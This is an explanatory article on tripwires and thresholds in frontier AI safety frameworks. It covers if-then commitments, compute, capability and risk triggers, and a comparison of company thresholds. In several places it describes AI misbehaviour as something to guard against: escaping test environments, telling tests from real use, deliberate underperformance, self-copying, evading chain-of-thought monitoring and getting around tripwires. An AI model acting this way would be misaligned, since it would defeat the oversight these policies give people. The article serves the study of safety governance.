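# Tripwires and early warnings in AI safety policy: thresholds, triggers and enforcement

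## What a tripwire is, and where the idea came from

In AI safety policy, a tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to take a specified action once an AI system meets it. The obligation usually falls on the company that built the system, and occasionally on a government. The action can range from running more tests to halting the system's training. Many tripwires appear in frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

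Tripwires are meant for a situation in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about the harm they might do arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may mean waiting until a disaster happens. With a tripwire, people who disagree about how dangerous next year's model will be can still agree on what to do if it turns out to be dangerous in a particular way. The agreement can be written as a promise, "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop", which people in the field call an if-then commitment.

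### The parts of a tripwire

Biological weapons are a convenient example because the published frameworks agree closely about them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that most frameworks contain a version of the same threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources available to them. Suppose a developer has adopted this threshold and is training a new model.

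A tripwire has to measure uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could do with other tools. A model that only repeats what textbooks and search engines already offer gives no uplift, however alarming the text looks.

To measure it, the developer runs evaluations, probably starting with simple ones, such as written questions about laboratory work, then moving to sessions in which biologists try to get dangerous help from the model. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that such tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that failed may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. This makes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, important, because a developer that puts little effort into it is likely to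 underestimate its models.

The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires new safeguards. (OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical; Google DeepMind calls them critical capability levels; Anthropic grades the safeguards instead, as AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.) The threshold in the example depends on what "significantly" means. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the earliest frameworks, objected to this sort of wording because reasonable people will differ over what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk, and a company facing an expensive safeguard has a motive to interpret the word in its own favour. The developer could instead specify, for example, that novices using the model must complete no more than twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in procedure as novices using only the internet. That is clearer,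 but it measures performance on the stand-in rather than the dangerous task, and the same review concedes that companies might then follow outdated criteria when they should be using their judgement.

A sensible developer sets an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The alert threshold is a test result at which staff act while there is still time. The developer runs early-warning evaluations to see whether the model is getting close. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Our developer might set its alert at the point where the model answers troubleshooting questions as well as a trained biologist. Such a model may still be no use to a novice in a lab, but the developer can no longer assume so. How wide the buffer needs to be depends on the tests. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that present methods require large margins and that better ones would allow smaller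 margins.

The required response usually consists of safeguards, the measures that lower risk. For a model that helps novices work towards a weapon, Bengio, Clare and colleagues list tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its refusals. Filters on a public product can wait until release, but the weights need protection earlier because a thief can take a model that the company never released. Some frameworks allow for deleting the weights, while others go no further than a pause.

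In a voluntary framework, the developer then decides whether the model has crossed the line. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable. The wording of the threshold also matters. An ambiguous test result triggers the rule "act unless tests rule out that the model gives significant uplift", but not the rule "act if tests show that the model gives significant uplift". In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The fullest version of this approach is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the developer cannot make that argument, the system stays off the market.

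The last part is what happens if the response never comes, and this is the least developed part of the frameworks. A law can attach a penalty, but a company's own document mostly relies on embarrassment. A study described in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives some evidence of how well that works. It found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights, which the biological tripwire would require them to do.

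### Four kinds of trigger

A tripwire can be based on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) compared the quantities developers might use to set a threshold, covering three of the four kinds of trigger now under discussion.

Training compute is the easiest to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a compute threshold applies duties to any model whose training took more than a given number of them. Compute serves as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. The Federation of American Scientists suggested 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an interim test of which developers need a framework, borrowing the figure from the 2023 US executive order on AI. The European Union's AI Act also contains a compute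 threshold. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold misses small models with dangerous skills and catches large ones with none. One fix is to count effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress but is less simple. The Forum advises using compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. Capabilities are more directly linked to harm than compute is, and developers can test for them today. But a capability is harmful only in some circumstances. A model offered to vetted users through a monitored service poses a very different level of risk from the same model released as a free download, and a threshold based on the model alone cannot account for that difference.

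A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given size may be, as aviation regulators do when they set a permitted rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold is the most direct expression of what people care about, but it is also the hardest to apply. Aviation has decades of crash data and well-understood ways of failing, while nobody has a record from which to estimate how often a chatbot will help to start an epidemic. Somebody would also have to state how many expected deaths are acceptable, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done when the Federation reviewed their first frameworks. A variant, which the Frontier Model Forum credits to Meta, avoids that number. The developer names the outcomes it regards as intolerable, describes the scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one. The Forum considers this a promising compromise,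 but it covers only the scenarios the developer has thought of.

A tripwire can also be triggered by an incident or observed behaviour, such as a user obtaining pathogen instructions or a model trying to escape its test environment. The Forum's brief does not include this type. Because the event has already happened, no one needs to argue about whether a laboratory test predicts the real world. However, the trigger comes late. That may be good enough for fraud or minor hacking, where small incidents tend to come before large ones, but the first incident with an engineered pathogen could be the catastrophe. An incident trigger also works only if someone notices the event and reports it, so it depends on monitoring in a way that a compute count does not.

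The four are fairly easy to combine. Our developer could use a compute count to decide which models get biological tests, a capability threshold to decide which need safeguards, and incident reports to find out whether the safeguards work. The Forum left open how best to combine them.

### From a switch to a written obligation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to limit what an AI far more intelligent than its makers could do. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, describes the method as testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. A longer summary by John Danaher, carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, distinguishes three kinds. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a confined AI that pick up any attempt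 to break out, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires are regular tests, and the project ends if the system shows a new skill, improves unusually fast or comes close to a capability threshold. With content tripwires, the makers watch the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final goals.

Bostrom thought a sufficiently advanced system might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody had foreseen, or that developers tired of having their work stopped might undermine it. Grace's notes add that a tripwire only stalls the system it guards, so a less careful developer elsewhere may then overtake it. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tripwire* still defines the term as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and automatically shuts the system down.

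By 2023 the systems in question existed, and researchers had turned to testing them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. They defined extreme harm as harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They recommended that developers test weaker models for early warning signs before a large training run and keep testing at intervals during it. If a result was worrying enough, developers should delay or pause the run, then study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. The paper did not specify how worrying a result had to be. It also advised companies not to promise customers a particular model by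 a particular date, so that they would still be able to stop. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted monitoring and incident reporting after release, because no test can anticipate everything that users will do.

Companies began to write the thresholds down in September 2023, when Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy. ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, had helped to write it and published an outline for such policies a few days later. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The Federation of American Scientists judged both companies' policies worth having, but too vague and not cautious enough. It worried that the companies might weaken the case for regulating them by looking responsible.

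In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for government policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with requirements that tighten if progress is fast and relax if it slows. The word "automatically" comes from the older idea of a tripwire, but here it means that a legal duty takes effect. Until such rules existed, they wanted the major companies to publish if-then commitments detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise. They also asked governments to prepare to license, and if necessary halt, the development of exceptionally capable systems.

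The next day, 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Going by AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to:

- set thresholds at which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
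- assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
- set out what it will do at a threshold, including a process to continue development and deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the line;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all, if no mitigation can keep the risk below the line.

On paper, the pledge has every part of a tripwire except the last. The signatories set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess their own compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may revise their approach if they explain the change publicly. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have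 to accompany it. As the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Within ten years the word had changed its meaning. Bostrom's tripwire was meant to stop the machine. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used the word for a capability that calls for strong and possibly costly safeguards, and the definition did not include a shutdown. This newer kind relies on developers to keep a promise to do something expensive, often when a finished model is worth most to them, so Bostrom's worry about impatient developers applies to it even more than to the original. His other worry also remains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to run a test without the system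 detecting it.

There are four competing views on how to make such promises hold. The first is that developers should fix thresholds and responses before commercial pressure can influence the decision. The second is that fixed thresholds are too crude for a science this young, and that developers should judge the overall risk of each model and publish their reasoning. The third is that legislators should write the triggers into law, so that compliance no longer depends on goodwill. The fourth is that a developer that stops alone only gives up its place to a rival, and that limits are worth having only if they bind every developer at once.

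## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

The first argument for fixed thresholds is that they appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) pitched RSPs both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops where dangerous abilities appear and otherwise continues. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made the same appeal to supporters of a moratorium, arguing that calls for a pause were nebulous and that RSPs were a concrete first step. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, addressed the sceptics in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, pointing out that such a policy requires no intervention if they are right.

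Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of fixing thresholds in advance, wrote a primer on it for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. He expects a sceptic to see little burden beyond running the tests. This slightly understates the burden. Painter mentions frontier companies with fewer than 30 employees, one of which might have to take its whole team off research to meet the security requirements. It would have to do this work before its model reached the threshold, because the protections must be in place by then.

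But thresholds are also largely meant to prompt early spending. A company that forecasts when its models will reach a threshold can work out what staff and security it will need by then. Painter says he has seen companies hire on this basis. He argues that a company's leaders tend to see the team that improves the models as essential and safety work as nice to have, unless a threshold makes it clear that unfinished safety work might delay the next model.

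Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and gave an insider's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes the company's policy made its models more resistant than they would otherwise have been to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) involving chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized building filters against these jailbreaks. Staff across the company then had to fit the filters into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions and make sure that partner companies ran the filters too. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, and even he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. Still, his account is a specific example of a written threshold leading a company to do tedious work.

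Fixing the threshold early should also leave less room to argue once money is at stake. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit chosen beforehand prevents this. They add that a company unable to move the limit may lower its estimate of the risk instead. At Anthropic, crossing the next thresholds would have implied a pause that no rival had to match. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure there to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy, and Karnofsky now opposes promises to pause unilaterally.

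When a threshold is fixed in advance, staff can no longer debate how to respond to a dangerous model, only whether their model is dangerous. That is probably still an improvement, since outsiders can check a test result more easily than they can check how much risk a company is willing to accept.

### A commitment from start to finish

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer examines one commitment in detail. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have such a coach. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis, and researchers were still testing whether even a human expert could coach a novice this way.

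The tripwire for the commitment is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. To make this less vague, Karnofsky suggests a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a chance of, for instance, more than 10%.

In the ideal test, determined novices would try to make the real weapon, some with the model and some without, and researchers would count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment. The closest substitute is to give novices harmless laboratory tasks that are as hard as the hardest parts of the real work, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, then use the transcripts to find where advice helps most and turn those moments into automatic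 tests for real models. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky was writing, is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

Most of these tests are easier than the real task. If a model fails an easy test despite a serious effort to elicit its best performance, the developer has good reason to think it would fail the real task too. The developer learns much less if the model passes, so Karnofsky allows for a safety buffer.

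The developer may deploy a model with this ability only if its safeguards would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. To check the first condition, the developer can hire a red team, a group of specialists who try to get around the safeguards, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. Security is harder to specify because a single weakness can make the other protections useless. Some developers use guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

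If the safeguards are missing, the developer should not deploy the model or even store it. A company should not finish training a model it has no acceptable way to store, so in practice this rule means pausing when the warning signs appear. METR's 2023 version was more lenient. A developer with inadequate security would protect the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

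### Choosing the capabilities

Companies had published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposed criteria for a good tripwire. It should be based on a plausible account of how a model could harm society, and describe an ability that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage must be very high, with either a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably respond to early cases by improving their defences. The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can install easy ones straight away without promising anything. The description of the ability must be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

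He would test for an ability with a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation of it that someone could in principle run within a year or so. His six candidate tripwires follow, each with the damage he thinks possible and a limit eval.

| Tripwire capability | Possible damage | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, going by COVID-19 | Amateurs attempt a safe task of equal difficulty with the model's help |
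| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts | Possibly much more than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Hard to quantify; includes damage to the legitimacy of elections | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per vote changed |
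| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year | Vulnerability researchers see whether early access to the model greatly raises their output |
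| Doing the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerating AI progress | Highly debatable; some people invoke extinction | The model attempts realistic research tasks, and the developer watches for faster progress |

AI research is on the list because models that can do it could bring about the other five abilities faster than anyone could prepare for them. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. Models that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more.

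Limit evals are meant for use once models start to pass the easy tests. If amateurs using a model complete the whole safe task, the model might still be of little help to a terrorist, because a controlled test differs from the outside world, but no harder practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly. Limit evals also help evaluators design cheaper tests, which they can justify by arguing that any model able to pass the limit eval would have to pass the cheaper test first.

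The list is provisional. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates of the damage from conversations with companies, government institutes and specialists, and none of the threats had yet received an in-depth public analysis. He considers the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than for some of the others. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, but many years pass without a comparable attack. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests are relevant when he weighs safeguards against their cost to business.

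### Two thresholds in sequence

A developer that has crossed a tripwire and added safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a second threshold for this decision.

The first of the two, the enabling capability threshold, is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. Crossing it does not mean that harm will follow, but the developer should then assess the risk more rigorously and consider stronger protection. At the second, the acceptable development or deployment threshold, the developer asks whether it can safely release the model or train it further with the safeguards in place. The answer depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, how well society could cope if they failed,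 and the form of release.

The Forum argues that this sequence helps developers avoid paying for safeguards too early or installing them too late. However, developers fix only the first threshold in advance, which they can do years ahead. The second usually requires a judgement about an existing model, made by people who know what a delay would cost.

That judgement also needs a baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023. This standard is stable but may be hard to keep to if rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. The developer can instead compare its model with what is available now and count only the risk it adds. The Forum warns that this second method allows "risk creep". If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises some risk by 2%, each adds little, but the risk ends up about 22% higher. The Forum's members disagree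 about which baseline to use, and it regards the question as open.

### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would start from the amount of risk that society is willing to accept and work back to the capability. They do this in three steps:

1. State the tolerated risk, as a likelihood and a severity of harm.
2. Build a risk model, which is a map of the paths that lead from a model's abilities to the harm.
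3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerated level.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 people or groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. Suppose a new model, released without safeguards, would raise each attacker's chance to 0.1%. The expected number would then be 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, so the model would add 0.045 expected successes a year.

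Now suppose that a regulator will tolerate an increase of 0.01 successes a year, which is one extra attack per century. If *p* is an attacker's chance of success with the model's help, the limit is reached when

50 × (*p* − 0.0001) = 0.01

which gives *p* = 0.0003, or 0.03%. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which a model triples an attacker's chance of success. The new model multiplies it by ten, so it needs safeguards. If these work by denying the model's help to some of the attackers, they have to stop at least 78% of them to bring the increase down from 0.045 to 0.01. The developer would still need expert judgement to decide what test result corresponds to a tripled chance.

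The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The threshold falls from 0.03% to 0.012% if there are 500 attempts a year instead of 50, and rises to 0.21% if there are five. Nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and a capable model might lead more people to try. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. To make the estimates harder to rig, they also suggest having separate assessors each estimate the risk at one stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the total.

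Even a rough calculation of this kind lets a developer compare cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps it avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk. The calculation can also show that a threshold is too strict. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was.

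Someone must still choose the tolerated risk, and other industries' figures are only a limited guide. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues nonetheless think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose a number for AI. They want the discussion to start early because it will be hard, and they note that companies already make the choice implicitly when they develop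 and release models.

### Are the risks too speculative?

A critic may object that this case rests on disasters that have never happened. No AI model has helped anyone cause a pandemic, the damage figures are informal estimates, and the safeguards cost money and delay useful products. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky acknowledges that the risks receiving attention today may turn out to be the wrong ones, and that some people doubt whether anyone can usefully weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance.

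One reply is that a developer whose models never approach a tripwire never has to pay for the expensive duties. The Frontier Model Forum also reserves these frameworks for harms that would be severe, fast or irreversible, and that AI makes more likely than existing tools do. There must be a credible pathway to the harm, though it may be an unlikely one. Karnofsky adds that companies are not waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before they build more powerful models, so it would be odd for them to wait for one before planning safeguards. He also argues that some safeguards, such as protecting model weights, would help against many threats, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

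A critic might answer that the point about conditional duties is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a test can be used to determine when the condition holds. METR admitted in 2023 that evaluations might constantly raise false alarms. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Conditional duties therefore offer sceptics somewhat less than promised, since the duties begin when a developer can no longer rule out the danger, which may be long before anyone shows that it is real. Whether acting that early is justified depends mostly on the size of the possible harm. It seems easier to defend for a pandemic than for the cyber tripwires, where Karnofsky himself is less sure of the damage.

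### What about openly released weights?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Users can then remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or take the model back. Some argue that a threshold is useless for open models because the developer cannot enforce any safeguard after release.

Karnofsky suggests applying the rule before release. A developer could promise not to publish the weights of any model that has the tripwire capability. He does not insist on this in every case, because open models bring large benefits. He thinks some risks might justify better security and usage restrictions on a closed model without justifying withholding the weights of an open one. The Forum's second threshold also lets developers judge open and closed releases separately.

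This reply works only for a developer that has made the promise. Once another developer publishes a model with the dangerous ability, a cautious company's restraint protects the public less. METR anticipated the general problem of incautious rivals and suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it said openly that its own work was no longer safe and pressed governments to limit all developers.

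A model that stays below a threshold in testing may also cross it later, when users fine-tune it or give it better tools. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then add filters or withdraw access, but one that publishes the weights can do neither, so it needs a wider safety buffer before release.

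## The thresholds companies have written, compared

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, and nine of them had set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which excerpts all twelve frameworks. The nine are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi) and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models). Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA promise safeguards but set no capability thresholds.

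All twelve companies have a procedure for revising their frameworks, and some use it often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI still used that version to classify a new model, Astra, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). By then a rewrite was under way, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It is the fourth edition in 23 months and was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

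The table summarises the thresholds in these two documents. For the other companies, it uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025. At least one of those companies, Anthropic, has since replaced its wording.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control or manipulation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps novices create known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None in this framework | Security controls; for weapons and cyber, also safeguards before release |
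| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Fully automates AI research | None in this framework | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm on the same scale | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can replace any Google team that improves AI | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | A recommended security level, and a safety case before release |
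| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons | Under investigation, no threshold | Replaces an entry-level remote researcher | None | A higher grade of safeguards |
| Meta | Uniquely enables a listed scenario, such as complex laboratory work by low-skilled groups | Uniquely enables a listed scenario, such as breaking into a fully patched corporate network | None; counted as an ability that strengthens others | None | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
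| Microsoft, High | Helps a person with a science education make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one | Helps people with low to medium skill mount highly disruptive attacks | Does several days of general work alone, or most coding at expert level | None separate from autonomy | Mitigations and release decisions according to the level |
| Amazon | Lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Replaces human researchers entirely | None | Appropriate safeguards |
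| xAI | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | No number set | None | Lies in half or more of the cases in a test of honesty | No deployment |
| G42 | Enables someone with introductory biology to develop a weapon | Automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | None | None | Substantially stronger safeguards |
| Magic | Lets a non-expert make a pandemic agent | Cuts the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | Replaces high-level researchers or dramatically speeds up scaling | Can sustain and copy itself through cybercrime | Strong mitigations |

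All nine companies have a threshold for biological weapons, seven for cyberattacks and six for automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and Magic have one for manipulation or loss of control, although OpenAI covers loss of control in a separate document.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's trial version of December 2023 already limited deployment or development based on a model's risk level. That version also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI removed in 2025 because they had played no part in running the framework.

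OpenAI's framework now covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability gets its own thresholds only if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale and OpenAI can measure it. The capability must also let people do something they could not do without frontier AI (for example, with the tools available in 2021), and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

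OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself and to deliberately underperform in tests. If OpenAI found a model deliberately underperforming, it would either find a way to draw out the hidden ability or assume a cautious upper bound for it.

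A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, such as a terrorist attack with a known pathogen, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. When a model reaches High in any of the three tracked risks, OpenAI must meet its High security standard, which includes strict access controls, layered defences, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. For weapons and cyberattacks, it must also have safeguards against misuse in place before release. To show that these safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

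At the High cyber threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before using it widely inside the company. A model that can attack hardened systems on its own might also get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to contain every other risk.

For all three risks, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the standard is written. Elsewhere, the framework adds that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so they presumably have to be working as well. But OpenAI had not written a Critical standard in April 2025, and the halt allowed it to postpone the hardest part of the document. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models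 reached Critical. It was still rewriting the text in August 2026, and two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

The self-improvement threshold is the most unusual of the three because it is based on a model's effect on OpenAI's own research. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI's leading indicator of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and its lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

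OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, the company could build three new generations before it met the lagging indicator. By then, abilities might already have outrun oversight, which the framework exists partly to prevent. In practice, the warning would have to come from the leading indicator, which has no numerical threshold.

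For ordinary releases, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The framework does not list these scores, and they do not alone determine whether a model has reached the threshold. An internal advisory group considers all the evidence and can ask for more, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the most capable settings, but still treats the results as a lower bound on the capabilities users might eventually get from it.

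### OpenAI's second framework, written for regulators

OpenAI also has an undated Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework, which partly overlaps with it, remained the foundation of its approach.

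OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this bar but fall well below severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI uses three tiers in place of High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are also very close. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public sources or give limited technical help. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

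The tiers for loss of control have no equivalent in the older framework. A Tier 1 model shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At Tier 2, the model does the work of an expert on long projects and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI considers these tiers provisional, except for the parts about self-improvement.

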